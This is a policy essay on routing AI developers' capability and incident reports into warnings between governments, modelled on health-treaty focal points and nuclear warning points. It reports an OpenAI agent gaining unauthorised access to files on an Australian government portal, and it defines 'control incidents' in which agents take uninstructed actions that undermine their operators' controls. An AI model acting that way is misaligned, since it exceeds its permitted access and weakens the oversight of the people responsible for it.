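# Which agency should turn AI developers' reports into notifications to foreign states

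## From a developer's report to a warning between governments

A developer report is a document that an AI company gives to a public body about a model's capabilities, its risks or an incident. EU law and California's SB 53 make some of these reports compulsory, and companies submit others voluntarily. The reports usually go to a domestic body, but the dangers they describe often extend to other countries because the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment are used everywhere. Treaties set out how states warn one another of disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. No comparable treaty covers AI, so a government that wants to send warnings about it must decide for itself which agency reads the company's report, who assesses it, and who may warn other states on the country's behalf.

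The problem became concrete in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, the model had found serious security flaws in nearly every operating system, Axios reported in *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, Anthropic had already briefed the Commerce Department, senior federal officials and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other critical systems.

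Other countries ran the same software and knew much less. Britain was the only country outside the United States to obtain the model, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the Miami Herald as *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times without getting access, and the president of Germany's cybersecurity agency had only conversations in San Francisco. A senior EU official said in The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* that governments were hearing only rumours about the model's capabilities. Governments took their questions to the company, and there were no agreed rules for handling such a model between states.

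### Four jobs

Turning Anthropic's briefing in Washington into a warning in Berlin or Ottawa involves four jobs. Somebody has to receive the developer report. An assessor has to judge whether it is accurate and how serious the danger is. Somebody has to decide whether to warn other states, which ones, and how much to tell them. This job includes clearance, the approvals a message needs inside a government before it leaves. Finally, somebody has to send the notification, a message from one state to another, or to an international body, warning of a danger.

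One agency can do all four jobs, or several can divide them. CISA's experience with Mythos shows how easily the first two can be separated. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that two weeks after the announcement, CISA still had no access to the model, although other agencies were using it. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that CISA had had full access for about a week and that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not yet set clear parameters for using the model. The public assessment came from Britain, where the AI Security Institute, a government-backed body, tested Mythos and confirmed in April that it could carry out complex cyberattacks that no earlier model had completed.

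*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American early-warning system, describes the domestic half of the route. "Finders" discover a dangerous capability, a "coordinator" in government collects their reports and passes on the noteworthy ones, and "defenders" act on them. In its worked example, a developer learns partway through a training run that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure unaided. The company tells the coordinator, who tells CISA. CISA verifies the evaluation, finds it alarming and takes it to the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. Federal agencies then work with the developer to find and patch weaknesses. The stated risk is to infrastructure in the United States and other nations, but the example only covers who receives and assesses the report, not who decides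 whether to warn other governments or who sends the warning.

CRITIC, an American system dating from 1959, carries urgent national-security messages. Any government official could write a warning, but only the National Security Agency (NSA) could transmit it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests adapting CRITIC for dangerous AI capabilities and letting contractors write warnings too. Because CRITIC served the US government's own communications, it is a much better precedent for sending warnings quickly through a single agency than for diplomacy. Australia is planning to divide responsibilities differently. Under proposals of 10 November 2026, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce safety duties on AI companies, while the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical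 expertise.

Each handover between agencies takes time and adds another risk that secret information will leak. But if a single agency receives and judges the reports, decides whether to notify other states, and sends the notifications, no other agency can catch its mistakes.

### Capability reports and incident reports

The difficulty of the assessor's job depends heavily on the kind of report. An incident report covers something that has already happened, while a capability report covers something dangerous that a model can do, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

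In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself, gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI discovered the breach during a retrospective review of 50 petabytes of data. Once it was found, an assessor could check it, because it had a date, involved a particular system, and had a victim that could examine what happened on its side.

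OpenAI's notice about Astra, then an unreleased model, offered none of that. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own risk policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A White House official confirmed that the company had voluntarily told the administration of its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

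An assessor reading that notice would have had to ask how many systems count as "many", how good their defences were, and whether the tests had drawn out everything the model could do. OpenAI itself took twenty-five days, until 1 September, to work through these questions and conclude in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

Outsiders may also dispute the evidence. Anthropic had presented a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, as a frontier discovery by Mythos. The Next Web reported that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, then showed that eight much smaller models could detect the same bug. His result does not contradict the British one, because detecting a single bug is easier than completing a whole attack. But an official who had both findings and no model to test would have struggled to judge how alarmed another country should be.

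Incidents are also more clearly defined than capabilities. In October 2026 US agencies defined a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and a "near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. For capabilities, many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* thought the existing definitions were too vague, and interviewees also said that a test built for one company's model may not transfer easily to another's. Testing has advanced since those interviews in 2024, but the threshold that Astra crossed was still one that OpenAI had written for itself.

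Legislators have mostly begun with the easier kind of report, which concerns harm that has already happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU AI Act and SB 53 require actual harm before most of their incident duties apply. They argue for escalation before harm when three conditions are all met: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. Their framework calls for immediate escalation if a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or if a developer loses control of a model. But it still ties escalation to what people observe once a model is in use, so it would probably also miss a finding like OpenAI's,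 which came from testing before release.

This emphasis seems backwards for warning other states. A capability report can arrive while defenders still have time to patch their systems, when a warning is most useful. That time may be shorter than developers expect. In April, Anthropic suggested that others would release comparable models more widely in about 18 months, but OpenAI published its notice about Astra four months after the Mythos announcement.

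### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separates the three activities in its title, which people often treat as one.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
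|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a qualifying event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among companies, researchers and governments | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

The Forum places "capabilities of concern", its term for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, under information sharing. A company may brief an agency about one informally, on terms that both find useful, so reporting depends on goodwill. The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits, and that broad mandatory triggers would bury serious reports under trivial ones. This argument has some merit, but it also suits companies that would otherwise have a duty to report.

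Developers had made rather thin voluntary promises to report to governments by late 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared their commitments. Anthropic undertook to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google DeepMind aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" of serious unmitigated risks. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI or Meta. OpenAI did inform the administration about Astra, so companies sometimes report without having promised to, but foreign governments cannot base plans on voluntary reports. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 has the same weakness. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American companies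 to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

The Forum also cautions that a mechanism for receiving reports does not create the capacity to act on them, and CISA's weeks without Mythos support this. A notification between states does not fit neatly in any of the three columns. It is formal, like incident reporting, it may come before any harm, like information sharing, and its sender is a government.

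### Who may speak for the state

OpenAI told Australia about the breach of its health portal by e-mailing a public mailbox. States that expect urgent messages from one another avoid this by naming a contact point, an office that sends and receives notifications and is reachable at all hours. It needs staff on shift, verified addresses and secure lines, but it does not need any knowledge of AI. States may also name a competent authority, the agency responsible for the substance of a notification, which has to understand the danger and answer questions about the warning. One office can fill both roles if it has the staff for both.

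Health law already uses a version of this division. The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the treaty under which states notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of health emergencies. Each state names a focal point, reachable at all times, which sends urgent messages "on behalf of the State Party concerned". The amended text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) adds a national authority to coordinate the treaty's implementation, and a state may give the two roles to one body or to two. (The IHR use the phrase "competent authority" more narrowly, for bodies that apply health measures.)

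A statute that lets a regulator demand documents from companies or fine them governs only its dealings with those companies. Authority to address a foreign government on the country's behalf has to come from a treaty designation, the constitution, or an instruction from the government of the day. Even a body with broad domestic powers may lack that authority. The European Union has common rules on matters covered by the International Health Regulations (IHR), but it is not a party to the IHR. A Council decision on the IHR amendments, reproduced by Lexaris, therefore provides for the Union to exercise its competence abroad through the member states. California's emergency services office receives reports under SB 53, but it belongs to a state government, which does not conduct American foreign policy.

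Technical bodies talk to their counterparts abroad. The American and British AI safety institutes signed a memorandum in 2024 on developing evaluations together, although *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* noted that it was not yet clear what they could legally share. Such contacts may well share technical details faster than embassies can. But an official who receives a message from a foreign testing institute cannot be sure that the other government endorses it, and the institute cannot commit its government to help.

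### Five tests for a route

A route for passing a developer's report to a foreign government must meet five requirements: speed, authority to speak for the state, technical judgement, protection of secrets, and resistance to political pressure.

Speed should be measured from when the company recognises a danger to when a foreign contact point has a message it can use. OpenAI identified the Australian breach in August and reported it on 10 September, a delay that Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, conceded was too long. The Straits Times reported that he also said some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know at once. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports. The obvious compromise is to send a brief first message that states what is uncertain, then a fuller one. In Astra's case, waiting for a settled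 answer would alone have taken twenty-five days.

The sender has enough authority if the recipient can verify that it speaks for its government and if it can act in an emergency without seeking new authorisation. To make a technical judgement, the assessor needs access to the model and people who can test it. An assessor that can only repeat the developer's conclusion does not meet this requirement, however quickly it responds.

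A developer's report may contain several kinds of sensitive information. Companies worry that a government will leak their intellectual property. Hoefer adds that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A report on a cyber-capable model may also describe flaws that have not been fixed. The notification has to contain enough for the recipient to defend itself and leave out details that would help an attacker who intercepted it.

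A government that treats a model as a strategic asset may prefer not to tell others what it can do, and a government in a quarrel with the developer may be tempted to overstate the danger. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national-security grounds, and the company had to disable both for every customer, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. Officials began easing the restriction on 26 June and later lifted it. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the episode confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about dependence on American AI. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the NSA was using its model. These accounts don't show that either motive distorted a warning, but a route still has to guard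 against both withholding and exaggeration. The assessor's finding should reach the person who decides without anyone softening or exaggerating it, and an official who blocks a notification should have to record why.

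## The health model: national focal points under the International Health Regulations

Governments have had a permanent route for warnings about disease since June 2007, when the IHR took effect in roughly their present form. The regulations bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. A country with a dangerous outbreak tells WHO, which makes its own assessment and decides what to pass on, so the country does not have to warn its neighbours one by one.

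Under the IHR, the duty to warn can begin before anyone is ill, because an "event" includes both an actual outbreak and "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". The escape of a virus from a laboratory could therefore count before anyone had caught it. AI laws are narrower if they require harm before most reporting duties apply. A state that wanted to pass on capability reports would need a definition closer to the one in health law.

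### From the clinic to the capital

Suppose a clinic in a port town admits seven people with severe pneumonia in one week. Two die, including a nurse who had been looking after the others. Tests for influenza and SARS come back negative, and nobody knows what the patients have.

Annex 1 of the IHR, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces with the latest changes, lists what each level of a health system must be able to do. At the local level, staff must be able to notice illness or death above what is normal for the time and place. They must immediately report what they know about the symptoms, laboratory results, likely source, number of cases and deaths, anything that affects how the disease spreads, and the measures taken so far. They must also start basic control measures at once, so the clinic in the port town would isolate its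 patients without waiting for instructions.

The report goes to a regional health office, which the IHR call the intermediate level. That office confirms that the cluster is real and decides whether it is urgent. An event is urgent if its impact on public health is serious, or if it is unusual or unexpected and could easily spread. The office sends everything it has on urgent events to the national level. (Countries without a regional tier give this work to local or national officials.)

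National officials must then be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours. By that stage the regional office, which usually has fewer specialists than the capital, has already filtered the reports. If it wrongly decides that the pneumonia is routine, the national deadline never starts.

### The four questions of Annex 2

The national assessor uses Annex 2, a decision chart that divides events into three groups. The assessor must always notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or human influenza caused by a new subtype. For some other diseases with a record of spreading quickly across borders, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, the assessor must always work through four questions. The same questions apply to any other event of potential international concern, even if its cause is unknown. The 2024 amendments specifically mention clusters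 of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause, like the one in the port town.

*National IHR Focal Points*, a set of training slides from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, gives short versions of the four questions. If the answer to any two is "yes", the country must notify WHO. The table applies the questions to the port town and to an invented cholera outbreak.

| Question | Unexplained pneumonia in a port town | Cholera in a remote district where it returns every rainy season |
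|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes: two of seven patients have died | Yes: the district hospital is full |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes: nobody can identify the cause | No: case numbers are normal for the season |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Probably: one patient works on a ferry to another country | No: few people travel in or out |
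| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Too early to say | No |
| Result | Notify WHO | No notification for now; reassess if the outbreak changes |

In the pneumonia case the first two answers are enough. The assessor does not need to identify the disease, and an unknown cause counts as a reason to notify. This would be worth copying for capability reports. An assessor asking similar questions about OpenAI's first notice on Astra could probably have decided the same day that the possible harm was serious and the capability new, without waiting for the company's final verdict. The answers still depend on judgement, because Annex 2 sets no number of deaths that makes an outbreak "serious".

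Article 6 requires the country to notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. If the regional report reaches the capital on Monday morning, the assessment is due by Wednesday morning and the notification by Thursday morning. The notification can be short, but the country must then keep sending details as it gets them, such as laboratory results, case counts and the help it needs.

The 24-hour limit for notifying WHO runs from the end of the assessment, and the local and regional stages have no limit in hours, only the word "immediately". Officials can therefore take too long to assess an outbreak and still notify WHO "on time". A process for AI reports could avoid this by setting a deadline that runs from the arrival of the developer's report.

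### An office that must notify but need not assess

The notification leaves the country through the National IHR Focal Point, the contact point that each state designates. WHO's *National IHR Focal Point Guide* derives four mandatory functions from the treaty:

- being reachable by WHO at all times;
- sending WHO urgent communications on behalf of the state;
- distributing information from WHO to the parts of government that need it;
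- gathering information from those parts of government.

The guide recommends that the focal point be an office, because no individual can answer the telephone day and night. The office needs a direct line and an institutional e-mail address, and its staff should not use private accounts. The guide also recommends that the health ministry, in coordination with the foreign ministry, designate the office by writing to WHO's Director-General. The foreign ministry is therefore involved once, in advance, and the focal point does not have to prove during an outbreak that it speaks for the country.

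Assessment is not among the four functions. WHO states in the guide that focal points are responsible for notifying but "will not necessarily be responsible" for assessing the risk. PAHO assigns the Annex 2 assessment to the technical units that deal with the kind of event being assessed. The focal point may guide or lead the process, but the technical units make the judgement. WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* explains that a government may also make its focal point responsible for the assessment.

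The split makes sense because the IHR also cover chemical and radiological events, and no single office could keep experts on all of them, so focal-point staff need to know which experts to call. For AI, the same arrangement would let a government use an existing round-the-clock operations centre as its contact point and leave model testing to a specialist institute.

The model works only if the focal point answers its telephone and can reach the specialists. WHO's Western Pacific office has tested this almost every year since 2008 with an invented emergency. Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025) analysed sixteen of these exercises in *Exercise Crystal*. On average, WHO could reach 99% of participating offices by e-mail but only 64% by telephone, and 80% sent the notification that the scenario called for. In 2023, when the scenario was a radiological event, 91% notified WHO, but only 52% contacted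 another agency or sector in their own country, against an average of 73% across the exercises that measured this. The organisers could only observe contacts made by e-mail, so these last two figures may be too low. Even so, focal points did better at contacting other agencies when the scenario was a new influenza, which they know well. Most governments would find a warning about an AI model even less familiar than a radiological one.

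### Incomplete information and reluctant governments

Assessors often lack the information to answer the four questions in Annex 2. Under Article 8, a country in this position should still keep WHO advised through its focal point and consult WHO on what to do. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" in this provision, which is stronger but still short of a duty. The country may also ask WHO to help assess the evidence.

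Consultation is easier for a government to accept because WHO limits what it shares. WHO does not make the information generally available to other states unless the country agrees or certain conditions hold, such as a declared international emergency, confirmed international spread, or evidence that the country cannot contain the outbreak. WHO must also consult the country before sharing. An uncertain finding like OpenAI's about Astra would suit such a channel well. Without an intermediary like WHO, the two governments would have to agree on confidentiality in advance.

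Other articles help WHO learn of outbreaks that governments hide or fail to report. Under Article 9, WHO may use reports from any source, including doctors and the press, but it must try to verify them with the country concerned before acting. Countries must also tell WHO, within 24 hours if practicable, about any evidence of a risk abroad that reaches them through infected travellers, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods.

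Once WHO asks for verification, Article 10 gives the country 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the danger. If the country refuses and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states, taking the country's views into account. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" here too. WHO still cannot enter a country without its consent or compel an honest answer, but it can ask for verification even when the focal point has reported nothing.

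No international body has a comparable right to question a government about an AI model. A national system for notifying other states about AI risks therefore has to do more to stop officials from suppressing warnings.

### Britain and the United States

Britain gives most of the work to one agency, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). Its protocol, *International Health Regulations 2005*, updated in September 2025, makes UKHSA the focal point for the whole country, the overseas territories and the Crown Dependencies. No other body should write directly to WHO on these matters. UKHSA also leads the assessment, together with its disease specialists and the health authorities of the affected territory.

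The Department of Health and Social Care must sign off every notification UKHSA makes, and the 24 hours include the time this takes. The department must also approve any informal message to WHO about an event that falls below the threshold. If doctors strongly suspect a disease that must always be notified, the protocol allows UKHSA to discuss it with WHO before a laboratory has confirmed it.

This arrangement is fast because the people who assess the outbreak work alongside the people who send the notification. The department also provides an outside check. But the protocol has no separate deadline for the department and no instructions for UKHSA if the department refuses. A slow or reluctant official could use up most of the 24 hours.

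The United States divides the focal point's work three ways within its Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), according to the department's *International Health Regulations (IHR)*, last reviewed in November 2024. An operations centre monitors messages around the clock. A programme in the Office of Global Affairs coordinates assessments across the government and manages the procedures. The Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response then authorises formal messages to WHO. Because a named official clears these messages, it is easier to establish who delayed a warning.

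Information about an outbreak has to reach the federal government before the United States can notify WHO. American doctors and laboratories report diseases to state or local health departments under state law, and the states pass cases on to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention largely voluntarily. When the United States accepted the IHR in 2006, it entered a reservation to protect this division of powers. Where the capacities in Annex 1 fall under the states' jurisdiction, the federal government promised only to bring them to the states' attention "with a favorable recommendation". The federal government can be bound to notify WHO of an outbreak even if it has no power to make a state report it.

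The United States also recorded an understanding on national security, under which it would not consider it practicable to report a health risk abroad if doing so would undermine its armed forces' ability to operate effectively. A government that treats advanced models as strategic assets would probably want a similar exception for AI. It would be better to write that exception down, as the United States did, than to leave officials to improvise one when a warning is due.

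The HHS structure was sensibly designed, but it is now open to argument whether the United States still has to notify WHO. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, and his administration declared it complete a year later. The administration also rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR, so any duties the United States still has come from the older text. Countries outside WHO can be parties to the IHR, but Article 64, which deals with non-members, does not cover a member that leaves.

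### Who can hold up a notification

The treaty requires the focal point to send notifications, but governments decide how much authority it has in practice. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) asked all 196 focal points about this in October and November 2019, just before COVID-19. The online questionnaire had 56 questions and was available in six languages. Representatives of 121 focal points answered, 105 of them in full.

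Focal points reported limits on their authority more often than a lack of expertise. About 96% said they had the expertise to discuss a notifiable event with WHO, but more than 35% said officials in other ministries or agencies had to clear their notifications. A lack of authority to notify affected how promptly they did so, according to 41%, and the same share named political challenges. Only 55% thought most or all of their colleagues in other relevant ministries knew how and when to involve them.

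The treaty gives focal points 24 hours to notify WHO after deciding that an event is notifiable, but 69% of respondents said they usually took 24 to 48 hours, and 28% said they took 48 to 72 hours, which is at least a day late. These answers may understate the delays, because respondents were describing their own performance in a survey run with WHO, and the 75 offices that did not answer may perform worse. Packer and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

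Just over half of the offices also said that concern about how WHO would use the information affected when they notified it, while 45% mentioned confidentiality, 40% their country's image and 33% tourism or trade. Only 5% said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency, and one of those gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact".

Largely the same team also conducted 25 in-depth interviews, which help to explain the figures. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi et al., 2021) reports that many focal points need approval from authorities outside the health sector, many of whom do not know the IHR. Some of these officials check the documents for accuracy, while others consider the harm that a notification might do to the country. The team found no evidence of deliberate non-compliance, but it relied on what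 the focal points themselves reported.

Another ministry can reasonably check the facts, but letting it weigh the harm to trade is much harder to defend. Article 6 makes notification compulsory once an event meets the test, and under Annex 2, likely trade restrictions are a reason to notify. The same distinction would be useful for AI. An economics ministry might correct a technical error in a warning about a domestic company's model, but it should not be able to stop the warning because publicity would hurt the company.

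In January 2021, the chair of the IHR Review Committee, which examined how the treaty had worked during COVID-19, similarly told WHO's Executive Board that focal points' "limited authority and status often lead to delays in notification". The chair added that carrying out the IHR required coordination across ministries, which was outside focal points' narrow mandate. Wilson and colleagues suggest that WHO share examples of laws and interministerial agreements that countries have used to speed up approval.

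The 2024 amendments added the National IHR Authority to solve the coordination problem. Its remit ranges from surveillance to the work of ports and airports, while the focal point remains the channel to WHO. Britain has given UKHSA both roles. Goddard and colleagues advise countries to define the two roles clearly and test the procedures, since a new body could otherwise disrupt a channel that already works. By WHO's count, the amended text applies to 182 of the 196 parties, and it is due to apply to Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia in September 2026.

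The new authority may bring other ministries into the system before an emergency, when there is time to explain it to them. But the treaty does not give it the power to approve a notification or overrule a ministry that objects. Governments have to grant that power in their own law. If they don't, the authority can only coordinate, and any ministry that could already block a notification still can.

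### Wuhan and the step from local to national

National officials' authority is of little use if reports do not reach them. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an electronic system so that hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to national officials. In December 2019, it should have carried the first reports of a new pneumonia in Wuhan. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals had instead deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the national system because they did not want to pass on bad news.

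According to the Chinese government, a Wuhan hospital told the district disease-control centre about unexplained pneumonia cases on 27 December. Three days later the city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals, and these soon appeared online. The commission published a statement on its website on 31 December, and WHO's office in China found it there. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January 2020. Article 10 allows one day for a reply, but WHO received details of the cluster on 3 January. On the same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease in a private chat.

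Under Annex 1, the local authorities clearly should have reported the cluster of severe pneumonia to the national level at once, because it was unusual, had no known cause and could obviously spread. The delay after 27 December lasted only a few days, and some of the time lost earlier in the month was probably spent recognising that the cases were connected. But WHO first learned of the outbreak from a public website, and its right to seek verification made up for the missing notification.

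China's hospitals could report directly to the capital, but local officials still interfered because the hospitals depended on them. A regional office that decided which AI developers' reports to send to the national government could also hold up important ones. It might misjudge a report or hesitate to embarrass a major local employer. Requiring developers to send each report to the regional office and the national assessor at the same time would remove that decision from the regional office. Penalties for withholding reports would give developers a reason to comply even if regional officials preferred them to wait.

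## The nuclear model: warning points and competent authorities

The operator of a nuclear plant usually reports straight to a national regulator, so nuclear-safety law largely avoids the regional stage of reporting that failed in Wuhan. That law grew out of the Soviet Union's failure to warn its neighbours after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening, after Sweden had asked for an explanation.

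States adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months later. It took effect within another month because only three states had to consent for it to apply among them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental nuclear organisation, passes on the warnings. Regional organisations can also join the convention for matters within their powers, as Euratom, the EU's nuclear-energy community, has done.

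### When a state must warn others

Article 1 requires a state to notify others only if there has been an accident involving a listed facility or activity. The list includes reactors, fuel plants, waste stores, shipments of nuclear fuel, and radioactive sources used in medicine or industry. The accident must have caused, or be likely to cause, a release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect radiological safety in another country. If an accident endangers only the country's own people, the government has no duty to notify other states, although Article 3 allows it to.

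Under the Convention, a government may have to send a warning when a release is likely but nothing has escaped yet, for example when a reactor loses its cooling. But an accident must already have begun. If an engineer discovers that a reactor of a common design could explode under certain conditions, the Convention does not oblige the government to tell other countries that operate the same design. This is the closest nuclear equivalent of a capability report. The IHR's broader definition of an event is a better model for this part of an AI agreement.

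The Convention also sets no dose or quantity above which a release becomes notifiable. At a meeting in Vienna in June 2001, officials from 58 parties to the Convention or its companion treaty on emergency assistance noted that each state decides for itself what an accident is, using "precautionary judgement" (IAEA, *Report of the First Meeting of the Competent Authorities*, 2001). The national assessor therefore has less guidance than Annex 2 of the IHR provides, and a reluctant government has more room to decide that nothing notifiable has happened.

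The Convention partly covers military facilities. Its list includes any reactor "wherever located", and participants in the 2001 meeting understood the Convention to apply to both civilian and military activities. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, but five states had separately promised to notify others of accidents involving weapons or tests. Governments negotiating about AI would face the same problem with models built for their armed forces, and some might accept only a separate promise.

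### A short message, then a fuller one

Article 2 requires the state to notify the IAEA, and every country that is or may be affected, "forthwith" of the accident and its type, time and location. The state can contact the affected countries directly or through the IAEA. It must then "promptly" send more detailed information. Article 2 sets no limit in hours for either step, whereas the IHR sets a 24-hour limit, so it is harder to show that a government was late.

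Article 5 lists what the fuller message must contain, but only as far as the state has the information at the time. The cause can be "assumed or established", and the state must add to the message at suitable intervals until the emergency is over. Officials can therefore send a warning while they are still investigating. The list would need more work for AI, but most items have a plausible counterpart in a notification about a dangerous model.

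| What Article 5 requires | What an AI notification could contain |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the developer found the capability, and what the model can do |
| Facility or activity involved | The model's name and version, and who can use it |
| Assumed or established cause, and likely development | How testers drew out the capability, and when the company plans to release the model |
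| Quantity and composition of the release | Whether anyone has stolen or published the model's weights |
| Weather and water conditions that could carry the release | Which software and networks abroad are exposed |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Test results, including any from outside the company |
| Protective measures taken or planned | Patches, limits on access and advice to defenders |

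Recipients may use the fuller information without restriction unless the sender provided it in confidence. This default suits radiation accidents, because people downwind need to know whether to stay indoors and nobody can use a wind forecast to make the accident worse. The same default would be dangerous for AI, because a notification might describe unpatched flaws. Those details should be confidential unless the sender says otherwise.

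Article 6 also requires the notifying state to respond promptly to questions from an affected state, as far as is "reasonably practicable". Someone who understands the accident therefore has to remain available after the notification is sent. An office that can only forward a developer's report would struggle to answer those questions.

### The warning point and the two competent authorities

Article 7 requires each state to tell the others which competent authorities and point of contact are responsible for sending and receiving these messages. The point of contact must be available at all times. States must promptly report any changes to the IAEA, which keeps the list of authorities and contacts.

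An IAEA manual, now called the *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication*, explains how the offices should divide their work, which the Convention does not. Each country has a national warning point, which must be reachable at any hour. Its staff receive incoming messages, confirm receipt and alert the right specialists.

The specialists work for a competent authority, and the manual distinguishes the authority for domestic accidents from the authority for accidents abroad. The first verifies what has happened, issues the country's notification and answers questions from other states. The second receives foreign notifications and works out what they mean for people at home. A country can give both jobs to one agency, but they require different knowledge. Officials need to understand the plant after a domestic accident, while after a foreign one they may mostly need to know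 about wind, rain and food. In Ireland, for example, contaminated food would be the main danger from a foreign accident.

A government could divide AI work along the same lines. The agency that warns other states about a domestic model needs staff who can test the model and access to its developer. The agency that responds to a warning about a foreign model needs to be able to get banks, hospitals and power companies to patch their systems. A specialist testing institute may be good at the first job but have no power to do the second.

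States follow the manual voluntarily. In 2001 a few told the IAEA that their existing structures did not fit the manual and that its terms had confused the roles. The IAEA let them keep their arrangements until they made an official change or agreed on something else. The manual also provides for a voluntary "warning message", which the IAEA may pass on to others. A notification system for AI could use a similar message when an assessor is worried but does not yet have enough evidence for a formal notification.

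### From a reactor to Vienna

Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant stands on the Danube, across the river from Romania. Suppose one of its two reactors loses some cooling during the night. The operator must notify Bulgaria's Nuclear Regulatory Agency of emergencies, incidents and even departures from normal operation. According to the *Country Fact Sheets* (2024) from HERCA, an association of European radiation-protection authorities, the operator is also responsible for the early warning of people within 12 kilometres.

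Bulgaria sorts emergencies at nuclear plants into four levels, following IAEA recommendations. An "alert" covers events in which the level of safety is uncertain or has fallen significantly, and requires people to evaluate the situation. A "facility emergency" threatens staff but not the public. In a "site area emergency", people on the site are much less protected, and preparations begin to protect those outside it. A "general emergency" involves an actual or potential release that requires urgent protection of the public. Declaring a general emergency at Kozloduy leads to an order to evacuate the area within two kilometres of the plant, without a new debate about whether the danger is serious enough.

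AI companies have no common scale like this one. The "alert" level would be especially useful to copy because operators can use it for problems they do not yet understand, such as OpenAI's early doubts about Astra.

The Bulgarian regulator must then judge whether the accident could affect another country. If it could, an official fills in an emergency form on the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), a secure website run by the IAEA. The official needs an account tied to an official role and must pass a two-step login. The system encrypts information in transit and in storage, according to the IAEA's leaflet *USIE*. Submitting the form alerts the IAEA, and once a report appears on the site, the system alerts users in other countries.

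Romanian officials can then read the report and send questions. USIE admits only officials whom states and international organisations have designated, so the Romanians do not have to work out whether an unexpected e-mail really came from the Bulgarian government. More than 1,400 people from over 150 countries and 19 international organisations have accounts. The website also holds the current list of official contact points. The IAEA does not publish the list in its manual, so that the channels stay free for emergencies. Even a modest version of this directory would be better than the public mailbox that OpenAI used in Australia.

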